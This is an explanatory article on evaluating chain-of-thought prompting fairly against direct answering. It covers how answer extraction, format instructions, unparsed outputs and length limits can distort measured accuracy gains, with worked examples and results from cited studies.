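# Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting fairly: when step-by-step reasoning helps or harms across task types

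## What does a comparison of step-by-step and direct answering measure?

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the prompt (the text a user gives the model) leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer, so it computes that answer from text that includes the steps. In direct answering, the prompt asks for the answer alone. Since 2022, researchers have compared the two by running one model on the same questions both ways and subtracting one accuracy from the other. The result depends heavily on the kind of task. *To CoT or Not to CoT* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found large gains from CoT in mathematics and symbolic reasoning and little or none elsewhere, and some studies report losses. This pattern may not be due to reasoning alone,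 because the difference in accuracy reflects everything that changes between the two runs, and reasoning is usually only one of those changes.

### One sum, two prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method under this name and illustrated it with an arithmetic problem about apples. Here are the two prompts and the model's two outputs, slightly shortened.

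| | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Example question in the prompt | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
| Example answer in the prompt | The answer is 11. | Roger started with 5. 2 cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question in the prompt | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6. How many has it now? | The same |
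| Model's output | The answer is 27. | It had 23 and used 20, so 23 − 20 = 3. It bought 6, so 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

With the right-hand prompt, the model reasons step by step because it continues the pattern of the example; the prompt contains no instruction to reason. This is few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples. Earlier researchers had trained models to write out solutions, but Wei and colleagues got the behaviour from the prompt alone, using eight handwritten examples for most of their mathematics benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, the examples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from about 18% to about 57%. Even in this first paper, the gains were uneven. Accuracy barely changed or fell on single-step problems, and smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse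 than with direct answering.

A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the solved examples, making the prompt "zero-shot", and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy on the arithmetic benchmark MultiArith rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The exact wording mattered a good deal, since "The answer is after the proof", which also invites reasoning, reached only 45.7%.

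Without an example to copy, the model could end its reasoning in any form, so Kojima and colleagues added a second prompt to collect the answer. This prompt repeated the question and the model's reasoning, then ended with the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Their program took the first number in the model's reply.

That phrase suits GSM8K and MultiArith, which are free-answer benchmarks where the model has to produce the number itself. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the model picks from listed options and must answer with one letter, so blind guessing among five options is right about 20% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning does not always lead to a single option. When asked what getting in shape requires, text-davinci-002 reasoned sensibly about exercise, diet and sleep, then chose three of the five options, although the benchmark accepts only one.

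### From question to score

Between a question and its score lie several links, which Sprague and colleagues write out formally. A prompt template wraps the question in instructions. The model produces an output. Answer extraction turns the output into a single answer, by a pattern-matching rule, for example, or by a second call to the model as in Kojima and colleagues' method. Finally a scoring rule compares that answer with the correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, then over $n$ questions

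$$\text{CoT effect} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{\text{CoT}} - s_i^{\text{direct}}\right)$$

in percentage points. A model that gets 75 questions in 100 right with chain-of-thought and 60 with direct answering shows a CoT effect of +15. (The same +15 could mean 15 questions gained and none lost, or 30 gained and 15 lost.)

The formula uses only scores, so a change at any link can affect the result. In practice, several links change together. For example, Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides an evaluation into a dataset of questions with target answers, a "solver" that produces the model's answers and a "scorer" that marks them. Chain-of-thought is an option in the solver. According to UK AISI's documentation page *Solvers*, the standard CoT template also asks for the final answer on its own line at the end, to make scoring easier.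 An evaluator who adds that template to a plain question therefore changes the answer format as well as the reasoning. The output also gets longer, which brings it closer to any length cap and gives the extraction rule more text from which it could pick out the wrong answer. Sprague and colleagues adjusted their extraction rules for each model and dataset for this reason, and they recorded where in each output the answer appeared.

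How much can one of these links matter? Kojima and colleagues ran their comparison twice, and the only thing they changed was the phrase that collects the answer. In one run it named the expected format, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is"; in the other it was just "The answer is". (In the CoT condition the phrase began with "Therefore".) Subtracting their accuracies gives these CoT effects:

| Benchmark | Type of answer | Phrase names the format | Plain phrase |
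|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Number | +61.0 | +56.6 |
| GSM8K | Number | +30.3 | +28.0 |
| Coin Flip | Yes or no | +78.6 | +34.0 |
| StrategyQA | Yes or no | +42.1 | −2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | One of five options | −4.2 | −8.6 |

The arithmetic results hardly change, but on StrategyQA, which asks things like whether a pear would sink in water, chain-of-thought goes from a 42.1-point gain to a 2.0-point loss. Almost all of that change comes from the direct condition, where accuracy was 12.7% with one phrase and 54.3% with the other. Random guessing would score about 50%, so lack of knowledge can't explain the 12.7%. Most likely, many outputs contained no plain yes or no for the program to find. Chain-of-thought accuracy was 54.8% and 52.3%, which is also not much better than guessing. Kojima and colleagues sensibly concluded that their method brought no gain on commonsense questions, though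 the 42.1-point gain alone would have suggested the opposite.

The few-shot comparison by Wei and colleagues controls better for answer format, because the examples in both conditions end with "The answer is". The CoT prompts still contain more text than the direct ones and lead to longer outputs.

### Three questions behind one number

People measure the effect of CoT prompting to answer at least three different questions. These questions need different baselines, so a comparison that works well for one can be useless for another.

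In practice, users need to know whether a step-by-step prompt scores higher than the prompt they would otherwise have sent, and few users forbid the model to think. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested three prompts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, running every question 25 times under each prompt. One prompt added "Think step by step." Another added "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." The default prompt added nothing. Compared with the direct prompt, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. But under the default prompt, models usually wrote a short chain of thought anyway. Some of the measured gain therefore arises because the direct prompt lowers accuracy by preventing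 reasoning the model would have done unasked.

The default prompt is a flawed baseline because Meincke and colleagues also removed the sentence that fixed the answer format. This is less of a problem for the practical question, because if a product's software cannot read the answers a prompt produces, that prompt is worse for that product and should score lower. The comparison should also include response time. In the same tests, step-by-step requests to models without built-in reasoning took between 35% and 600% longer than direct ones. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give both methods equal computation, for instance by having the model answer directly under several prompts and combining the results.

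Whether the written steps cause the better answers is a separate question, and format problems only distort the answer to it. The right baseline is an output that matches the chain of thought in everything except the content of its steps. Wei and colleagues ran control prompts for this purpose. More recent work alters the steps themselves. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in three or more steps, corrupted one step (changing a 2 to a 7, for example), deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The model then gave a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, but in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

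The two figures are not quite comparable, because in that run Jia and Mu altered numbers and operators on GSM8K but verbal claims on BIG-Bench Hard. When they altered numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic, though, errors carried through in 64.5% of cases, so the difficulty of the task seems to matter more than the kind of corruption. The 3.9% probably doesn't mean that the steps are useless on GSM8K. The model could keep writing after the corrupted step and may have redone the calculation, and a model that can recover from a wrong step may still need the correct ones.

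Tests of this kind also have a format problem. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model reading a finished chain mostly follows any answer stated explicitly in it, regardless of what the earlier steps imply. An experimenter who corrupts that statement will see the model's answer change and may wrongly attribute the change to the reasoning. Some steps in a long chain may also contribute nothing to the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain before answering whether or not the prompt asks for one. The researchers estimated the probability of the final answer after each step. The models often settled on their answer within a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and stopping there shortened the chains by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

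Direct answering can also be used to measure what a model can do without writing any steps. This matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning, because they can't see what the model works out without writing it down. The relevant measure is the direct score itself, compared with the score expected from guessing. The prompt should rule out written reasoning but otherwise help the model as much as possible, which a bare zero-shot prompt often fails to do. In Kojima and colleagues' tests on MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% when asked directly with no examples and 33.8% with eight examples that showed only questions and answers. The higher figure is the better estimate of what the model could do without written steps, but even that is a minimum, because a better prompt might have raised it. Wei and colleagues similarly call standard prompting "a lower bound"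 on what models can do. A poor direct prompt also makes chain-of-thought look more helpful than it is. Zero-shot CoT scored 78.7% on MultiArith, which is 61 points above the first direct score but 45 above the second.

### When models reason by default

In 2022, whether a model reasoned depended mostly on the prompt, but now much of it depends on training. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace of its step-by-step work on the task. DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 trains the model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The training rewards a correct final answer in the right format, but not the steps themselves. Models trained this way still learn to write out explanations, backtrack and correct themselves.

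Model developers now let users set the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's documentation lists effort levels from "none" to "max", though the available levels depend on the model, and Raschka counts five or six for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, while earlier models default to medium effort and do not offer "none". Anthropic's default has changed in the opposite direction. According to its *Migration guide*, a request that omits the setting runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 but with thinking on Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic bills for the thinking even when it does not return the text. An evaluator who moved an old comparison to Opus 5 without changing the code could end up with reasoning in both conditions.

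Some settings let the model partly decide whether to reason. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort. A comparison of low and high effort may therefore measure the effect of reasoning at all on easy questions, but the effect of more reasoning on hard ones.

For users, the practical question is now how much accuracy a higher effort setting adds over a lower one on a given kind of task, and whether the gain is worth the extra tokens and time. Telling a reasoning model to think step by step adds little. Meincke and colleagues found that the instruction changed the average accuracy of three reasoning models from 2025 by about three percent, upward for two and downward for the third, and increased response time by 20% to 80%. It has also become harder to measure what a model can do without reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.1, thinking is always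 on, and Anthropic notes that a request to disable it returns an error. Asking for only the answer can still shorten what the user sees, but it cannot guarantee that the model reached the answer without reasoning first.

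## How can reading the answer wrongly change the result?

Answer extraction is usually easy with direct answering, because the whole output may be "C". A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and the model may discuss every option and change its answer. The extraction program may find no answer (an unparsed answer) or pick up something other than the model's final answer (a misread answer). Both errors are more common in long outputs, so they tend to lower the chain-of-thought score more than the direct score, sometimes enough to make a real gain look like a loss.

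### Seven ways to find an answer

Suppose a question asks what happens to the pressure of a gas as it cools in a sealed steel tank. The options are (A) it rises, (B) it doubles, (C) it falls and (D) it stays the same. A model writes: "Option (A) would need heating. Cooling slows the molecules, so the pressure drops. Final answer: `\boxed{it falls}`. Option (D) would need a flexible container." A human reader sees at once that the model chose C, but not all of the usual extraction methods identify that answer.

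| Method | How it works | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict phrase match | Looks for a fixed phrase, such as "The answer is", followed by a letter | Nothing |
| First valid label | Takes the first option letter in the text | A |
| Last valid label | Takes the last option letter in the text | D |
| Boxed answer | Takes the contents of the last LaTeX box | "it falls", which does not match the letter C |
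| Model-based extractor | Another model reads the output and names the option chosen | Probably C |
| Second call | The model gets its own output back, followed by "Answer:", and completes it | Probably C |
| Answer probabilities | Compares how likely the model is to write A, B, C or D straight after "Answer:" | Does not read the output |

Most evaluation programs carry out the first four methods with regular expressions ("regexes"), which are search patterns for text. Regexes take little compute and anyone can rerun them, but each one is written from a guess about how the model will phrase its answer. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) prints a real output from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on which several of them fail. A strict phrase rule finds nothing, because the model wrapped its final answer in LaTeX and gave the option's text instead of its letter. A looser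 phrase rule picks up an answer from the middle of the reasoning. A rule that takes the last single capital letter returns "C", which is a unit of measurement in the text of an option. The paper also describes a problem with questions about which statement is *not* correct. The model may call several options correct before it names the exception, and a rule that searches for "correct" then takes one of those.

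Scoring rules can also misread numbers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a rule for a multilingual version of GSM8K that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. In German, "1.000" means one thousand, but this rule would read it as 1.

Evaluators often extract answers with a sequence of rules, using a weaker rule when a better one fails. The standard program for MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question, looks for "answer is" and a letter, and later falls back on the last stand-alone letter from A to J. *ABCD* (2026) uses a similar sequence and picks an option at random if every rule fails. Its first rule worked on over 95% of outputs for most models but on only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, leaving the remaining 20–30% of their outputs to weaker rules or random picks.

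A model-based extractor handles unusual phrasing better, and it is usually given the question too. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini reads each question together with the response and returns a letter, with regexes as a fallback if it returns none. An extractor that has the question may answer it instead of extracting the answer from the response.

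Answer probabilities avoid the search, which makes them popular for direct answering, but using them on a chain of thought requires a second call. They can also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions under 12 differently worded prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, Google's Gemma-2-9B scored from 25% to 90% by answer probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model marked the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Some of that improvement may come from letting the model explain itself before it answers, which answer probabilities don't allow, rather than from better reading. Rules can also work well. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a rule that checks whether two expressions are mathematically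 equivalent, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

### How reading errors turn into bias

Let $A$ be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of questions on which the answer it settled on is correct. Let $r$ be the chance that the program scores a correct answer as correct, and $f$ the chance that it scores a wrong answer as correct. (The second can happen when the program misreads a wrong answer and lands on the right option by luck.) Correct answers then add $A \cdot r$ to the score and wrong answers add $(1-A)\cdot f$, so

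$$\text{observed score} = A\,r + (1-A)\,f$$

This is the classical formula for measurement with an imperfect test, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. Here is what it does to a comparison in which chain-of-thought truly helps but the program reads long outputs less well:

| | True accuracy | $r$ | $f$ | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 60% | 0.99 | 0 | 0.60 × 0.99 = 59.4% |
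| Chain-of-thought | 70% | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 56.6% |
| CoT effect | +10.0 | | | −2.8 |

A true gain of 10 points appears as a loss of 2.8. To see where the gain went, write $c$ for chain-of-thought and $d$ for direct answering, and subtract one observed score from the other:

$$\text{observed effect} = (r_c - f_c)(A_c - A_d) + A_d\big[(r_c - f_c) - (r_d - f_d)\big] + (f_c - f_d)$$

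In the example, the three terms are +7.8, −12.6 and +2.0 points. The first is the true gain, reduced by reading errors. The other two do not depend on the gain, so the program would report a loss of 10.6 points even if reasoning had no effect on this model.

If $r$ and $f$ are the same in both conditions, the last two terms vanish. The observed effect is then too small, but it keeps its sign as long as the program accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A program that is equally mediocre in both conditions is therefore less of a problem than one that works well in one and badly in the other. In the example, the 10-point gain disappears once the program misses 16% of the correct answers in the chain-of-thought condition.

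Reading errors also vary between benchmarks, so they alone could make step-by-step prompting appear to help on one task family and harm on another. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often regexes failed to find an answer in the outputs of many models. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, they failed on 8.1% of ARC-Challenge outputs, 32.4% of GPQA outputs and 47.4% of MMLU-Pro outputs. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, the figures were 0.0%, 3.6% and 1.3%.

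### One model, scores from 15% to 77%

Jo and colleagues measured how much the extraction method matters for five open reasoning models. They counted every unparsed answer as wrong. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-32B and for R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason.

| Extraction method | MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | GSM8K, R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
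| Strict phrase match | 15.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Flexible rule from the evaluation software | 47.2% | 33.3% | 69.2% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 52.6% | 93.5% | 54.8% |
| Wider set of answer phrases | 68.4% | 89.6% | 63.1% |
| Last single capital letter | 66.8% | – | – |
| Software's own rule for MMLU-Pro | 72.1% | – | – |
| Second call | 77.0% | 95.0% | 76.0% |

Only the third row involves a different prompt. The others reflect different ways of reading the model's answers, and the choice of reading can change which model looks better. On GSM8K, R1-Llama-8B scores 36 points above Qwen3-32B with the flexible rule but 19 points below it with the second call.

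The lowest scores are extreme cases that a careful evaluator would notice. Jo and colleagues took most of their MMLU-Pro rules from their tests on MMLU, an older benchmark of exam questions with only four options, so some of the rules didn't suit MMLU-Pro. The smaller gaps are more worrying because they are easier to miss. The software's own MMLU-Pro rule gives a believable score of 72.1%, but that is 4.9 points below the score from the second call.

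On MMLU itself, Jo and colleagues also ran each model without reasoning. The last two columns here subtract that score from each of the two reasoning scores:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning, best rule | With reasoning, second call | Gain, best rule | Gain, second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4% | 82.1% | 87.1% | +3.7 | +8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.7% | 83.8% | 85.0% | +8.1 | +9.3 |
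| Qwen3-8B | 72.2% | 82.1% | 83.3% | +9.9 | +11.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.0% | 64.8% | 68.8% | +11.8 | +15.8 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 77.6% | 80.7% | +11.4 | +14.5 |

When the best rule is used to extract answers, reasoning seems to help Qwen3-32B less than half as much as the 14-billion-parameter model. When a second call is used instead, the two gains are nearly equal. The rule-based gains are also weaker evidence because Jo and colleagues scored the runs without reasoning by a different method, answer probabilities, which never leave an answer unparsed. The second call is closer to a like-for-like comparison because it also lets the evaluator compare the probabilities of the options following "Answer:", after the model has reasoned. I would therefore trust the second call's 8.7 more than the rule's 3.7, provided that the second call extracts the model's existing answer and does not produce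 a new one.

### Where programs and people disagree

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared extraction methods with human readers. They ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and four annotators read 1,000 of the outputs without seeing the correct answers. Two of the prompts closely match the conditions of a CoT comparison. The constrained prompt required an answer in the exact form "Answer: [label]", and the chain-of-thought prompt required reasoning first and then the same line. The table gives each method's agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

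| Reader | Constrained prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 18 regexes, first match counts | 97.9 | 84.3 |
| xFinder-Llama, a model trained to extract answers | 98.4 | 89.7 |
| Another human annotator | 98.7 | 97.0 |

Both prompts ask for the same final line, yet the programs are much worse at reading the answer after a chain of thought. People are hardly any worse, so the answer can be found in most of these outputs.

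The scores that Molfese and colleagues list for each model show what this does to the CoT effect. Subtracting the constrained score from the chain-of-thought score gives 24 effects, one for each of the eight models on each of three benchmarks. In seven of the 24, the effect is negative when regexes read the answers and positive when xFinder does. No case goes the other way. All seven come from three of the weaker models:

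| Model | Benchmark | CoT effect, regexes | CoT effect, xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU-Redux | −5.4 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | OpenBookQA | −3.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ARC-Challenge | −4.2 | +2.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU-Redux | −5.4 | +0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | ARC-Challenge | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenBookQA | −3.4 | +0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | −0.3 | +1.6 |

Many of the positive effects are too small to count as evidence of a gain. The losses are more instructive. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 questions from MMLU, a 5.4-point loss looks too large to be due to chance, yet it disappears with a better method of extracting the model's answers.

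Requiring a rigid answer format to avoid these problems can lower a model's score. When xFinder extracted the answers, the constrained prompt scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU-Redux than a prompt with no format instruction, and 2.5 points lower on the science and mathematics questions. On humanities questions the prompts scored about the same. This is probably because models given no format instruction can reason without being asked, as Meincke and colleagues saw under their default prompt, and that reasoning helps more with calculating an answer than with recalling a fact.

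### Does a second call solve the problem again?

In most of Jo and colleagues' tests, scores are highest when a second model call is used to read the answer. This could be because the second call reads answers more accurately, or because the model uses it to work out a new answer. If the model does work out a new answer, part of the measured effect would come from an extra attempt that the direct condition doesn't get.

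An extractor can answer the question itself instead of extracting the model's answer. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder texts which stated that one of the listed options was correct and easy to identify, without saying which. It should have returned "no valid answer". On ARC-Challenge questions, xFinder-Llama named an option 67.6% of the time, and 82.3% of those choices were correct. Guessing among four options would be correct about 25% of the time, so xFinder-Llama was solving the questions.

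Those texts contained no answer to extract, but most chains of thought contain one. Jo and colleagues tested this more usual case by having other models make the second call. Llama-3.2-1B scored 86.5% on MMLU when it read Qwen3-32B's reasoning, while Qwen3-32B scored 87.1% when it read its own. In Molfese and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B got fewer than half of the MMLU-Redux questions right by itself. It could not have reached 86.5% by solving the problems, so it must have taken nearly all of those answers from the text. This fits the argument of *The Last Word Often Wins* that a model reading a finished chain mostly follows the answer stated in it.

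The evidence is less reassuring for weaker models. R1-Llama-8B's outputs scored 68.8% when it made the second call itself, about the same when very small models made it, and 71.2% to 72.5% when the three larger Qwen3 models did. The larger models may have read the answers more accurately or solved the problems themselves, and the scores alone don't show which.

The second call has the most room to solve the question itself when an output stops before the reasoning ends. Such outputs made up 2.8% of Qwen3-32B's total on MMLU, and the best rule already scored 37.1% of them as correct. Even if the second call got all the rest right, that would explain only 1.8 of the 5.0 points it added. For R1-Llama-8B, the same calculation gives up to 4.9 points, more than the 4.0 the second call added, so new solutions could account for the whole gain.

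An evaluator can limit the problem by using a small model for the second call, one that does badly when it answers the questions by itself, and by using the same call in both conditions. It also helps to count how often the second call contradicts an answer stated plainly in the first output.

### What to do with unparsed answers

In some outputs, even a person cannot find an answer. Molfese and colleagues' annotators marked 29 of 250 chain-of-thought outputs this way, compared with 5 of 250 constrained outputs. Of the 29, 11 gave conflicting answers, 10 reached the token limit, 7 did not match any option and 1 was a refusal. An evaluator can count such outputs as wrong, drop them or ask the model again, and the choice can change the conclusion.

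*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) shows how much the treatment of unparsed answers can change a result, though it compares two versions of a model rather than two prompts. Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model on two logic skills and tested it on a third, picking the conclusions that follow from a set of premises. With unparsed answers counted as wrong, training cut accuracy from 36.7% to 21.3%. With unparsed answers dropped, accuracy fell only from 37.7% to 35.0%. Training had mainly reduced the share of outputs that reached an answer, from 97.3% to 61.0%. Rabern and colleagues conclude that the model's judgement had not declined. That is plausible, but the 39% of questions without an answer may have been harder than the rest, in which case 35.0% overstates the trained model's accuracy.

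Dropping unparsed outputs is safe only if they would have been correct as often as the others, which there is good reason to doubt. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, excluded unparsed answers from their accuracy figures. Of the failures they examined, 47% contained contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were breakdowns such as endless repetition. Long outputs are also wrong more often. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that 97% of the models they tested used more computation on wrong answers than on correct ones.

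Suppose a model answers 100 questions. When it is asked directly, the parser finds an answer in every output, and 68 are right. With chain-of-thought prompting, the parser finds an answer in only 80 outputs, and 60 of those are right. A careful second call would recover an answer from each of the other 20, and 5 of those would be right.

| Treatment of the 20 unparsed answers | Chain-of-thought accuracy | CoT effect |
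|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 60 of 100 = 60% | −8 |
| Drop | 60 of 80 = 75% | +7 |
| Ask again with a second call | 65 of 100 = 65% | −3 |

Dropping the 20 questions turns a loss into a gain because they are mostly hard and are removed only from the chain-of-thought condition. Removing them from the direct condition too is fairer but still distorts the result. If the model had got 8 of them right when asked directly, it would score 60 out of 80 in both conditions, and the effect would be zero instead of −3. The comparison would then cover only the questions on which chain-of-thought produces a readable answer.

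Counting unparsed answers as wrong works well for estimating how a prompt will perform in a product. A second call is better for measuring the effect of reasoning itself. Running the whole question again is not equivalent, because it gives more extra attempts to whichever condition has more unparsed answers. Whichever method is used, the evaluator should report the number of unparsed answers in each condition and the scores with all of them counted as wrong and with all counted as right. In the example, chain-of-thought accuracy lies between 60% and 80%. The direct score of 68% falls inside that range, so without a second call the evaluator can't tell whether reasoning helped or harmed accuracy.

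### How to audit an extractor

Extraction can be wrong even when few answers go unparsed. A rule that takes the last capital letter nearly always finds one, and its errors go unnoticed until somebody reads the outputs. The auditor should draw a random sample from each condition and each task family, including outputs that the program scored as correct. A person then records the final answer in each output, or "none", without seeing the correct answer or the one the program extracted. Comparing the person's readings with the program's gives $r$ and $f$ for each condition.

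Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, set a good example by checking their answer extraction by hand. They compared how well eight models solved travel problems in isolation and within a conversation, and used another model to extract the answers. They then read 5,760 outputs, 30 for every combination of task, model and condition. The extractor was right 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the task, but only 93.5% of the time for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

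Srivastava and colleagues checked 500 outputs and reported errors separately for each extraction rule. Their program extracted the wrong answer from 0.3% of the outputs it read with the boxed-answer rule, 1.8% with answer phrases, 2.4% with code blocks and 8.7% when it fell back on the last lines. If one condition sends more outputs to the fallback rule than another, it will therefore contain more misread answers, even though both use the same program. The overall success rate of 98.7% is harder to interpret because it is higher than the rate for any single rule.

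Some audits are weaker than they look. Rabern and colleagues report 98–99% accuracy on 100 outputs, but GPT-4o both extracted the answers and did the first check. People read only the five outputs it flagged and ten others, so they could easily have missed an error that GPT-4o tends both to make and to overlook. In the mathematics test in *GEMS* (2026), a person inspects every answer that the script marked wrong and restores those that were right. This corrects $r$ but not $f$, because nobody checks the answers marked correct. That would do little harm in the worked example, where $f$ is tiny and the corrected effect would be +10.6, but $f$ can be much larger when there are few options and the rule always returns a letter. Prucs and colleagues' procedure has a similar bias. When their regexes find nothing, a judge model is given the correct answer and the last 20 tokens of the output, and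 judges whether the answer is there. This step can only raise a score, and it is used more often in the condition with more unparsed answers.

The hand-read sample can also correct the scores. Kartáč and colleagues subtract from the program's score the average error it made in the sample:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{program's score on all outputs} - \text{average of (program's score} - \text{human score) in the sample}$$

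They do this separately for each task, model and condition. In the worked example, a sample of 100 chain-of-thought outputs would contain about 14 correct answers marked wrong and perhaps one wrong answer marked correct. On average, the program's score is 13.4 points too low, and the correction raises it from 56.6% back to 70%. A sample of 100 can reveal an error of that size but not measure it precisely, because the correction has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Reading 400 outputs would halve the standard error.

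Another method solves the bias formula for the true accuracy, which gives $A = (\text{observed score} - f)/(r - f)$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with $r$ and $f$ estimated from a hand-labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it can introduce bias if it uses one set of error rates for both sides of a comparison. In the worked example, averaging the rates from the two conditions gives $r = 0.895$ and $f = 0.01$. Correcting both scores with these averages increases the apparent loss from 2.8 points to 3.2, although the true change is a gain of 10.

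## How can answer format and length limits be mistaken for an effect of reasoning?

A comparison can be unfair even when every answer is extracted correctly, because the two prompts may differ in what they ask or allow the model to write. Four problems are common: only one prompt states an answer format, a structured format puts the answer before the reasoning, solved examples teach the format in only one condition, or a token limit cuts off the longer outputs.

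### Only one prompt states the format

Suppose an evaluator writes "Reply with the letter only" in the direct prompt and "Think step by step" in the other. The first instruction rules out reasoning and also fixes the form of the answer. The second leaves the form open, which makes unparsed and misread answers more likely. The evaluator can fix this by giving both prompts the same last line:

| | Unmatched | Matched |
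|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Reply with the letter only. | Do not explain. Write one line: "Answer:" and the letter. |
| Chain-of-thought | Think step by step. | Think step by step. Then write one line: "Answer:" and the letter. |

The length of the instructions can matter too. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested models on 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, using two prompts that both asked for reasoning in ordinary prose. One was a single short instruction, while the other was about 15 times as long and also asked the model to restate the problem, list the known values and verify each step. The longer prompt lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 80.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 62.3% to 53.7% for GPT-4o mini, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy hardly changed. Comparing a detailed CoT prompt with a one-line direct prompt could therefore understate the benefit of reasoning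 by about 8 points.

### The answer comes before the reasoning

Software often needs a model's output in a structured format such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a named field. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked models for two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. In one of their tasks, Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of several names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN". In JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response put the answer first, like this:

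`{"answer": "NRDN", "reason": "The last letters are N, R, D and N."}`

When a model writes its answer before its reasoning, the reasoning can't improve the answer. The model is answering directly and then adding a justification, even if the prompt told it to think step by step. An evaluator who compared this with ordinary direct answering would probably find no effect from chain-of-thought prompting and might wrongly conclude that reasoning doesn't help.

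Leaving out the reasoning field can also lower accuracy. In Fan's tests on MATH, GPT-4o scored 17.0% when the JSON had only an answer field and 58.7% when it also had a field for reasoning. The reasoning field should come before the answer field, and the evaluator should check the order in the outputs as well as in the prompt. Order can also matter in ordinary prose. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) argues that an instruction to state the conclusion first can cancel the benefit of a prompt that otherwise sets out good reasoning steps.

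### The dispute over structured output

Field order explains only some of what Tam and colleagues found. They tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine prompt variants each. Stricter formats generally lowered reasoning scores, while JSON mode often matched or beat plain language on classification. When a model first answered in plain language and then converted its answer to the required format, its scores barely dropped. Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions impair reasoning.

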